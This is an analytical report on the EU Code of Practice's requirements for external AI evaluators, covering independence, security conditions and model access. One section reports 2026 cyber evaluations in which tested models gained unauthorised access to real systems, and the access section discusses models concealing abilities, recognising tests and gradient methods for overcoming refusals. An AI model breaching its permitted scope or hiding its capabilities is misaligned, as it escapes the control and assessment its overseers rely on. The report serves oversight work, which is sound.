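Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have "significant domain expertise" in the systemic risk, along with technical skill and experience in evaluating models. Each is of limited use without the other. A virologist who has never tested a language model will know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, but may prompt the model poorly and so underestimate its capabilities. A machine-learning engineer may prompt it well but be unable to tell whether its advice about a virus would work.

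Appendix 3.4 has a list of indicative qualifications for evaluation teams, internal or external. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they are:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
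- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

An evaluator needs only one of these qualifications, and because the list is indicative, someone with none of them could still qualify. The team as a whole must combine technical and domain knowledge, but each member need not have both. For example, a team of two biosecurity researchers and two engineers who had built a widely used benchmark would fit this description well.

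The allowance for new fields matters most for loss of control, where few people have three years of directly relevant experience. For harmful manipulation, a signatory could presumably count years spent studying propaganda or consumer fraud. Someone can hold a relevant doctorate without ever having run an evaluation, but the separate experience requirement in Appendix 3.5 should exclude such a person.

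A small evaluator is unlikely to have every skill needed. In guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn that evaluation can call for experts in fields from mental health to cybersecurity, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The Code makes this easier to manage because its duty applies risk by risk, so a signatory can hire one organisation for biology and another for cyber offence.

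The chapter lets a signatory rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff. The signatory then doesn't have to audit the evaluator's workforce, but an understaffed evaluator that wants the contract has a reason to give the assurance anyway. This rule covers only staffing levels, so the signatory still has to check the team's expertise itself.

Developers agree that outsiders can add expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments also add "robust methodological independence". An evaluator with its own tests may well find something that the company's staff missed. However, it could design every test itself and still rely on the company for its income, so the Code's definition of independence goes further.

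### What the definition of independence covers

Under the glossary, an evaluator can be an individual or an organisation, but must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or on any company that belongs to it or is associated with it. An individual academic can therefore qualify, but a research company that the developer owns cannot.

Financial dependence must mean more than being paid, since the drafters could have banned fees if that were what they meant. The obvious case is an evaluator that would struggle to stay in business without the signatory's money.

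Operational dependence is harder to define. Appendix 3.4 obliges the signatory to provide evaluation teams with computing power and engineering support, so ordinary help with a test cannot disqualify them. The term probably covers an evaluator that needs the signatory's staff, offices or computing power to keep its whole organisation running. An evaluator would be dependent in its management if it shared executives with the signatory or if the signatory could appoint its directors.

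An evaluator with none of these ties could still sign a contract that let the company rewrite its findings. The definition therefore requires freedom from control "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, not just examples, so even an honest evaluator does not meet the definition without both the safeguards and the policies.

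The chapter does not specify the contract's terms. At a minimum, the contract would need to give the evaluator final control over its conclusions and prevent the company from withholding the fee or ending the work because of an unwelcome result.

The definition has a gap because it covers only ties to the signatory and its subsidiaries and associates. An evaluator owned by a rival developer would have no dependence on the signatory, but it might have a motive to exaggerate the model's dangers. A suitable conflict of interest policy ought to rule this out, but the glossary doesn't specify what the policy must contain.

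### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to help it set requirements for the evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gave them nine days to apply for an online workshop. The Office sought applicants with experience in high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models and their systemic risks, or a record of influential work on AI governance with a focus on such evaluations. It had already built up a Network of Evaluators through workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. Network members who could show a focus on the topic only had to state their membership.

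Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations selected by the Office took part in a workshop on 15 July 2026. The Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a page that accompanied the workshop report on 21 October. Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and to the criteria for financial and management independence. The feedback was positive overall, but some participants raised questions and concerns, which the Office replied to at the workshop and in the report.

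The Commission's page does not list the criteria, the points available, the participants' concerns or a pass mark. The Commission describes the report as the AI Office's current view, which may change as the field develops. The Office says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system, so it may not share all of it.

The Commission presents the system as part of how the AI Office checks whether providers comply with the AI Act. It does not indicate that a signatory must choose an evaluator above a certain score. The Office is more likely to use the system to help decide how much weight to give external evaluators' results in a Model Report.

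Two details on the page suggest that the Commission is taking a fairly demanding approach. First, it wants evaluators to be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", which is a broader requirement than not depending on the provider. For example, a modest fee might influence an evaluator that could easily do without it. Second, the Commission traces the role of external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, although that provision does not mention them. On this reading, the criteria could matter even to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

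A score suits competence better than independence. Competence comes in degrees, and a strong publication record can make up for a short career, but the Code requires evaluators to have none of the three kinds of dependence. If the Office added up the points, an evaluator with excellent staff and one dominant client could outscore a competent evaluator with no ties. To stay within the Code's definition, the scoring system would need a minimum for independence that expertise could not offset.

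The participants also had an interest in the outcome, since the Office chose them partly for their experience in evaluating models and may later score some of them. They could favour criteria they already meet. The Office would have struggled to write workable criteria without such people, but their interest is a good reason for it to publish the objections and its answers in full.

The proposal covers only evaluators that providers engage. In its call, the Commission excluded both the Act's scientific panel of independent experts and the experts it may appoint under Article 92 to evaluate models on its behalf.

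### AEF-1 and its critic

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Several organisations have adopted it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They publish answers to a list of questions about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest.

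SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, used the AEF-1 standard when it evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before release. It disclosed that it had four business days for the work. AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as often necessary, and the Code calls the same period appropriate for most evaluations. The disclosure gave readers a reason to treat the results with caution.

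AEF-1 requires that the company under test did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises these rules in detail in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a blog post of 3 December. His main complaint is that AEF-1's questions are too narrow to reveal many conflicts.

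One checklist question is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples involving METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator. METR assessed Anthropic while one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but it recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee who had joined METR also contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

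His link for the first example leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR was evidently more open than the checklist required. That is to METR's credit, but it also supports the criticism, because a less scrupulous organisation could have completed the same checklist without disclosing anything further. The Forum could fix this by adding a question about recent jobs and current discussions about future ones.

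His second objection is about competitors. AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. The Code's glossary has the same gap. He points to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control, so the example establishes only a possible conflict.

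He also considers the standard too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and argues that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some of his other complaints are weaker because they concern the document's length and references, not the quality of its rules. AEF-1 is 19 pages long, against about one page for the equivalent policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and about a third of its 39 references are to the Forum's own side.

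He describes only one response from the Forum's side, which came before this post. He had already written about its members' ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees, and people involved in the project had referred him to AEF-1. In September 2026 the Forum had also published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside companies. It would bar ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, so it would cover a competitor that controls the evaluator but not one with a small shareholding.

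### Four hard cases

Under the Code, an evaluator can accept a fee from the developer whose model it tests and still count as independent. A fixed fee, which the developer must pay whatever the result, is compatible with the definition of independence if the evaluator has enough other income. A bonus for a favourable finding is incompatible because it gives the developer direct influence over the conclusion.

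The evaluator's wish to be hired again is a harder problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly who wrote two laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares this to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. The comparison fits the Code well because the signatory chooses its evaluator and can choose another next time.

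Refusing fees does not make an evaluator fully independent if it needs access from AI companies to do its work, because it could lose that access. METR said in one report that it works with unreleased models and gets some free computing power, but takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees. NPR quotes METR as acknowledging that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

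An evaluator that earns most of its income from a single developer clearly fails the test of financial independence. A hypothetical €1.5 million contract, for example, would be vital to an organisation with an income of €2 million but minor for one with €30 million. The Code sets no threshold between these extremes. The AI Office could set one, perhaps with a higher limit for an evaluator's first years, because new organisations often start with very few clients and a strict limit from the beginning would keep them out.

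Size does not guarantee independence, however. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator, but their relationship also involves promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses. Accenture could presumably survive without Anthropic's fees, but it might hesitate to publish findings that made the tools harder to sell. On a narrow reading of the glossary, Accenture would not count as financially dependent on Anthropic, so the objection would have to rest on the requirement for a suitable conflict of interest policy. The Forum's September terms would exclude any evaluator with other significant business with a frontier AI company.

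The third case is an evaluator whose staff includes many former employees of the developer. Their past jobs don't make them dependent on the developer, and may be why they know where to look for weaknesses. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that the careers of people with enough expertise will probably "have crossed" with the companies.

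Former employees may also have kept shares. An evaluator with most of her savings in the company she is testing should not work on that evaluation, because she has a personal stake in a good result. If she has sold the shares, the main concern is loyalty to old colleagues or the hope of returning, which a waiting period of a year or two would reduce. Evaluators can also have current personal ties to AI company staff. METR disclosed that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close relationships with such staff, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of those staff.

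A government institute has the strongest claim to financial independence because the state funds it. Britain's AI Security Institute is a leading example, and the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter praised it for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those hires give it many of the same career ties as private evaluators. It may also need the companies' cooperation to get access, and its government may want good relations with them for economic reasons.

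*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, classes the government institute as a "second party", along with OpenAI's own network of outside testers. It treats third parties, such as journalists and unaffiliated researchers, as the most independent. This classification helps describe how close an evaluator is to the company, but the Code defines independence differently. A government institute can meet the Code's definition if the company has no say over the institute's conclusions.

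### How many evaluators there are

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies. Some are tiny, such as Harmony Intelligence, which had four research engineers when it described its first year in *Third-Party Evals*, another FAR.AI talk. By then it had worked with two leading AI companies, a government and a grant-maker, mostly on tests for catastrophic risks.

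CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups in an industry with record amounts of capital. Most evaluators are non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model". Philanthropy has paid for part of the work, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it too unpredictable and too small to support the field as it grows.

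By a rough estimate, outside testing under the Code would occupy about five teams full time all year. This assumes that each of the seven signatories that probably have systemic-risk models needs outside tests for all four specified risks twice a year, or 56 evaluations in total. At 20 business days each, those evaluations would take 1,120 working days.

A few dozen organisations could manage that if any team could test for any risk and developers spread their launches evenly, but neither is likely. SecureBio specialises in biology, for example, and its staff could not simply take over a test for loss of control. If three companies launched models in the same month, they would need up to twelve teams at once. The shortage is therefore worst for particular risks at particular times, and it will grow as American companies and legislators call for more outside testing. California alone has passed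 laws on evaluator standards and an evaluator registry.

Public bodies are trying to help the field grow. UK AISI reports that an international network of similar institutes completed its first guidance on best practice, meant to support third-party evaluators, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. Common methods should make it easier for a new organisation to reach an acceptable standard, though they do not provide it with an income.

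### Strict and loose criteria

Strict independence criteria could leave signatories with nobody to appoint. If the AI Office treated every fee and every former job as disqualifying, much of this small field would be ineligible. A signatory could then rely on the exemption for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, and release its model without any external evaluation.

Loose criteria for choosing evaluators could be worse than a failed search. A signatory that finds no qualified evaluator must allow for extra uncertainty and justify the absence. If it appoints a compliant evaluator, it no longer has to do either. That evaluator may still find a technical fault, but its approval could make the signatory's case for release look stronger than it is.

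The AI Office can avoid much of this dilemma by applying some rules to individuals instead of whole organisations. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a relevant company join the discussion of a medical guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could help to build a test without judging how OpenAI's model performed on it. An organisation with forty staff can easily divide the work this way, but one with four may have to turn down the contract.

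Other strict rules would do almost no harm to the field. Good evaluators don't need to charge fees that depend on the result or negotiate jobs with a company while testing its model. The AI Office could ban both practices immediately and require evaluators to publish their past jobs and shareholdings.

Financial dependence on one client is a harder problem, because an organisation cannot solve it by reassigning staff. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Siegel-Singh would have governments contribute too, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. Such a fund could increase the number of independent evaluators and reduce their reliance on any one company, provided that developers did not choose who received the grants, because evaluators would otherwise have to please several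 developers instead of one.

With a fund, each company could still replace an evaluator that had criticised it. The AI Office could discourage this by comparing a signatory's Model Reports over time and asking why it dropped a well-qualified evaluator after a bad result. The Code would not need to change, since signatories already have to explain their choice of evaluators.

Evaluators could also come from outside the specialist organisations. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the chapter's vice-chairs, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can act as evaluators. Many university researchers have the qualifications listed in Appendix 3.4 and no financial tie to a developer. The bigger obstacle for them may be the chapter's security requirements, which are hard for a small laboratory to meet.

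## Security and confidentiality conditions on evaluators

An outside evaluator may handle an unreleased model, sometimes in a version that answers dangerous requests. A leak could do serious damage, so the Code lets a signatory impose security conditions. But the signatory also decides which evaluators are secure enough, and a company that wants to avoid outside testing could use security as an excuse.

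### The conditions the Code allows

Four provisions of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues support conditions on evaluators before release.

| Condition | Where it stands | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate internal and external information security protocols | Appendix 3.5 | Every evaluator |
| Agreement to protect commercially confidential information | Appendix 3.5 | Evaluators who need such information |
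| Background checks | Appendix 4.4, point 1 | Employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that control it |
| Appropriate security measures for the evaluation | Appendix 3.4, point 1 | Teams with deeper access than ordinary users, for example to a model's internal calculations |

The Code does not specify a standard for evaluators' information security protocols. The signatory's own systems must at least withstand attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, but evaluators don't have to meet that standard. Attackers who cannot break into the signatory's systems may try an evaluator that holds a password to the model, so a signatory has good reason to ask how its evaluators store passwords and test results.

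The confidentiality agreement is required only if the evaluator needs confidential information. Most evaluators will need some before release, since even a model's name and launch date may be secret. The greater danger is an overly broad agreement. A signatory must include available reports from its evaluators in the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The signatory could therefore write an agreement that covers the findings and later cite it to justify leaving a report out. A narrower agreement would protect technical details and leave the evaluator free to publish its conclusions.

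Background checks take priority over the duty to give access, because Appendix 3.5 grants access "without prejudice to" them. They apply only to people who might gain access to unreleased parameters or the systems that protect them, so they do not normally apply to an evaluator who only sends prompts to a model. The Code does not define what a check involves, and it lets a signatory replace this and other listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective.

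Unlike the other three provisions, Appendix 3.4 requires the *signatory* to secure an evaluation that involves deeper access. The extra risk is therefore primarily a reason to protect the evaluation rather than to refuse it.

A signatory has a weaker case for strict conditions on evaluators if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The Code exempts the less capable model from its entire security commitment, including background checks.

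### How the form of access can reduce the risk

A company can often address a security concern by changing how the evaluator accesses the model. For models on the market, Measure 3.5 mentions a hosted interface, access on the company's premises, company-supplied hardware and public download of the parameters. Appendix 3.5 has no such list for tests before release, so a signatory can choose any form that gives the evaluator adequate access.

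With a hosted interface, the evaluator sends prompts over the internet and the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the risk of model theft as medium for this access and high for an evaluator who can read the parameters directly. The medium rating reflects the risk that someone queries a model systematically and trains a copy on its answers.

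In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's parameters soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A hosted interface would have prevented that leak because the researchers would never have held the parameters.

The Code also recommends limiting how much output an interface can produce, to make theft harder. The same limit can cause under-elicitation, so Appendix 3.2 lists adjusting rate limits as one way to measure a model's full abilities. A signatory can satisfy both provisions by raising the limit for the evaluator's account and closing the account when the test ends.

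Working on the developer's premises suits tests that need the model's parameters or internal calculations, because nothing has to leave the building. However, it requires more travel and staff time from the evaluator, who must also bring unpublished tests into the developer's offices. A laptop supplied by the developer avoids some of the travel. The developer can restrict the laptop to a single task, but if it also installs monitoring software, that software may record the tests.

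An isolated environment can protect both the provider and the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes "clean rooms", physically or logically isolated digital environments for analysing sensitive information. Some use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that shields data even from the machine's operator. The Code already recommends secure enclaves, as appropriate, to protect unreleased parameters while a model is running.

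### What researchers propose for deeper access

Research on deeper access mostly looks for ways to combine it with security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. A black-box evaluator sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box evaluator can inspect everything inside the model. A company can use these levels to set stricter conditions as access deepens, instead of applying one set of rules to every evaluator.

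*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) treats on-site work as the preferred format but considers it unfeasible for now. It therefore examines the threats to remote evaluations and groups the technical safeguards under five headings:

- **Input privacy:** neither side has to reveal what it puts into the test.
- **Output privacy:** the results do not give away the secrets behind them.
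- **Input verification:** each side can check that the other supplied the right model or data.
- **Output verification:** each side can check that the result is genuine.
- **Flow governance:** the two sides control jointly who may use which information, and for what.

In a simple version, the developer would load its encrypted model into an enclave and the evaluator would load its encrypted questions. The enclave would run the test and release only the scores, so the developer could not read the questions and the evaluator could not copy the model.

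This works best for tests with fixed questions and answers. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which an evaluator reads the model's answers and decides what to try next. That evaluator needs to see far more than a score, so legal safeguards and trust in individuals still matter.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. They list controls for each kind of risk, including passwords that expire automatically, hardware security keys, staff screening, enclaves and environments from which nobody can export data. Even a very small evaluator should accept expiry dates and security keys, because they are cheap and because stolen passwords and accounts left open too long increase the danger at every level of access.

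Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how strict the conditions are. Even so, Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions and want protections that match the specific threat. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and their examples do not necessarily come from external evaluations. The case for basic precautions is strong, but there is much less evidence that evaluators have been a common source of leaks.

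### The ban on storing or analysing tests

The Code also protects evaluators from the developer. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs or outputs of test runs "without express permission from the evaluators". If a developer kept the questions, it could train its next model on them, and a good score would then mean little. It could also see a test going badly and adjust the model to pass that test without making it safer.

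The ban covers storing and analysing the data, so it is broader than a promise not to train on it. After release, however, a signatory may store and analyse evaluators' results to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

Developers have good reasons to monitor how evaluators' accounts are used, because someone could use a stolen password or a member of the evaluator's staff could misuse a model that lacks safeguards. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that include reviewing logged sessions and looking for suspicious patterns in queries. Before a model's release, both would normally require the evaluator's permission because they involve storing or analysing test traffic.

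Ordinary commercial settings can cause the same problem. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That rule is defensible for customers, but a signatory that applied it automatically to evaluators before release would breach the ban.

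A company can still monitor login times, the computer's location and the amount of computing power used without the evaluator's permission, because these are neither inputs nor outputs. This information may be enough to reveal a stolen account. An automatic filter that reads each prompt analyses the input even if it stores nothing, so on a literal reading of the Code the evaluator has to agree to it.

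### Whether a contract can require permission

The Code does not expressly prevent a company from asking, in the contract, for permission to store and analyse evaluation data. A signed clause is express permission, and an evaluator may be happy to accept a security log. A standard contract becomes a problem if it offers access only to evaluators who let the company store and analyse everything. If every signatory used such a contract, the ban on storage and analysis without express permission would not protect any evaluators.

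A clause that makes evaluators give up another protection in return for adequate access is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, because signatories already owe them that access. Signatories are also asked to interpret the chapter's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. An evaluator's permission is only a formality if refusing would mean losing the work.

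A narrow clause is easier to defend. For example, the company could keep encrypted logs for 30 days and open them only after a specific security alert, with notice to the evaluator. Only a "clean team" would read them. Brundage and colleagues define this as staff who see confidential information but are insulated from competitive decisions. The contract would ban using the logs for training or to improve the model's test scores. An evaluator with especially sensitive questions should be able to negotiate an alternative, such as running the monitoring itself.

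If an evaluator rejects a broad confidentiality clause and the company then reports that it could not find an evaluator, the AI Office should ask to see the clause before accepting that explanation.

### The 2026 incidents and the halt to outside cyber tests

In several cyber evaluations in 2026, including some in environments run by outside organisations, the AI models being tested gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Background checks and confidentiality agreements do not address this risk, because it comes from the model rather than the evaluator's staff.

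Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July. On 31 August, the company announced that it had resumed external testing after a pause of several weeks, according to Reuters.

The Code has no exemption for a pause of this kind, and stopping evaluators for safety reasons does not count as failing to find qualified ones. A company whose new model needs outside cyber testing should normally delay the release until the tests are complete. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, a day after it announced that testing had resumed. The dates alone do not show how long outside evaluators had with that model.

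Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions that now apply to every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, tests must run in a hardened, isolated environment without internet access. Evaluators should verify the isolation before each evaluation, check that the tasks are solvable and tell the model exactly which targets and actions are permitted. They should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time, with a system that ends the test and alerts a person if the model goes beyond those limits.

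The monitoring requirement suits the Code well because it has the evaluator watch the test, so the developer can know that someone will intervene without storing or analysing the traffic itself. It will still be a burden for a small organisation, which may need to build a monitoring system before it can begin testing. Developers could reduce this burden by providing monitoring software that evaluators run themselves.

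Anthropic follows the same practices internally and does not impose them on customers who use models with normal safeguards. It is also willing to discuss internet access where a test requires it. These conditions are reasonable, especially since Anthropic accepts part of the blame, acknowledging that it had relied largely on one layer of defence and that its monitoring had missed third-party evaluations particularly.

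### When a security condition becomes a refusal

The Code does not specify when a condition goes too far, but a starting point is its glossary's definition of "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A condition that would exclude a competent evaluator should therefore pass three tests.

1. Is it tied to the access that the evaluator has requested?
2. Does the company apply it equally, including to its own staff and contractors with similar access?
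3. Is there a less restrictive way to achieve the same protection?

The Code does not explicitly require companies to treat evaluators and their own contractors equally, but a company that lets its contractors work without a precaution will struggle to show that the precaution is necessary for evaluators.

Suppose an American developer accepts only US citizens as evaluators, although no law requires it to. The evaluators would use a hosted interface, without access to the parameters. This condition amounts to refusing every foreign evaluator, and it has little connection to the access given, since citizenship is a poor guide to whether someone will protect a password. It also fails on equal treatment if the developer employs foreign engineers who can access the parameters. A less restrictive alternative is to check evaluators individually and give them accounts that expire after the test.

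Suppose a developer demands a formal information security certificate from a non-profit with four staff. Getting one can take months and cost more than a small organisation can afford. If the non-profit wanted to keep unreleased model parameters on its own servers, the demand would be closely tied to the risk. The developer would not have to hand over the parameters to an organisation with unproven security, but it could offer access on its own premises instead.

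If a non-profit evaluator only wants to send prompts, requiring a security certificate is excessive. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing evaluators' "security posture" before access begins, and a short assessment could check how the non-profit stores passwords and transcripts. The developer could also supply locked-down laptops. Requiring the certificate would be even harder to justify if the developer had accepted a large consulting firm without one for the same work.

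A developer should publish its security requirements with its public call for evaluators and explain which forms of access would avoid the strictest ones. If it mentions a required certificate only after a four-week call has closed, applicants have no time to obtain it. The Code allows small signatories to ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation but does not offer similar help to small evaluators.

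### National security and export law

A company has less choice when its government imposes the condition. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

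The ban also covered cyber defenders from international partners (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). On 26 June the Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them.

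The June order mattered most to evaluators because it treated access to a model through a hosted interface as an export. The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. The order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, so a foreign evaluator could not have avoided it by working in the developer's American offices. Secure forms of access address most other concerns, but they do not exempt an evaluator from a restriction based on nationality.

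Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented and reports that an Anthropic customer challenged it in court. The legal basis is therefore doubtful, but a company that receives such an order can hardly ignore it while a court decides. The government does not publish such letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so an evaluator may be unable to check a company's claim that the law forbids access.

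The Code allows a signatory to redact its Model Report where national security law requires it, but has no equivalent exception for outside evaluation. A complete ban on foreign access would rarely conflict with the Code, since the company could not offer the model in the EU either. The harder case would be a licence that allowed sales to European customers but let only Americans access unreleased versions or versions without safeguards. The signatory could then appoint an independent American evaluator, because the Code does not require evaluators to be European. Foreign law would therefore seldom explain a complete lack of outside evaluators, though it might explain the absence of a particular one.

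Developers can also restrict access without a legal ban. Anthropic worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before launching that model. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, although similar American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The June controls had ended by then. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He may be right, but the episode does not establish that the US government told Anthropic to exclude the institute.

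A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. An EU agreement with the United States could specify which European evaluators an American licence would cover, something a developer cannot promise on its own.

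## Giving evaluators adequate access, information and time

An evaluator that meets the security conditions still needs enough access to run a meaningful test. Under Appendix 3.5, the signatory must provide "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", and Appendix 3.4 lists what these can include. The same list applies to the signatory's own evaluation teams, so an outside evaluator can reasonably ask for whatever the internal team had.

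### The items in Appendix 3.4

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. Software converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token. An evaluator who sees only the finished text learns what the model wrote, but the logits also show how close it came to writing something else. This matters for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 50 times has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer was by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

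Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and scoring the next token. They can help an evaluator detect information that the model represents internally but does not write, such as that it is being tested. Evaluators usually do this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the relevant pattern. Gradients show how the output would change if the input or the model's parameters changed slightly. An evaluator can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to overcome a refusal, instead of guessing at wordings.

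The chain of thought can show why a model failed. If the reasoning contains a basic error, the model probably lacks the knowledge. If the model works out the right answer and then gives a wrong one, it may be hiding an ability. But this reasoning is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning does not prove that nothing is wrong.

The version with the fewest safety mitigations is often a helpful-only version, which rarely or never refuses requests. Testing it shows what the model can do without safeguards, and therefore what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

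Appendix 3.4 also covers information about the model. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message, helps an evaluator tell whether the model cannot answer a question or is following an instruction not to. Evaluators can use training data to check whether the model has already seen the test questions, in which case a high score may only reflect memorization. They can use the company's test sets and past results to look for gaps in the internal tests instead of repeating them.

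Evaluators also need computing power for long runs and repeats, and staff and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted scripts with indentation errors. Someone had to read the transcripts to see that the problem was in the code rather than the biology.

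The list does not include fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. But the Code includes it in Appendix 3.2 among the techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in Appendix 3.3 as a form of attack that safeguards should withstand. Outside evaluators have to follow both appendices, so they have a good argument for fine-tuning access when a test depends on it.

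### From ordinary queries to the model's internals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes three increasing levels of access, which cover most of these items. Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, a helpful-only version or the safety filters switched off | Can the model do this when someone prompts it well? |
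| Grey-box | See logits, some activations and the filters' responses; change how the model picks tokens; fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data | How likely is the behaviour, and can a little training bring it out? |
| White-box | View and change all activations and gradients; set the goal of the fine-tuning; inspect the filters directly | Is the model concealing an ability, and why does a safeguard fail? |

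Other researchers classify access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts helpful-only versions and custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with training data, source code and internal documents. "Black-box access" could therefore mean a bare chat interface or a much more useful arrangement with a helpful-only version and visible reasoning, so a list of what the evaluator received is more informative than the label.

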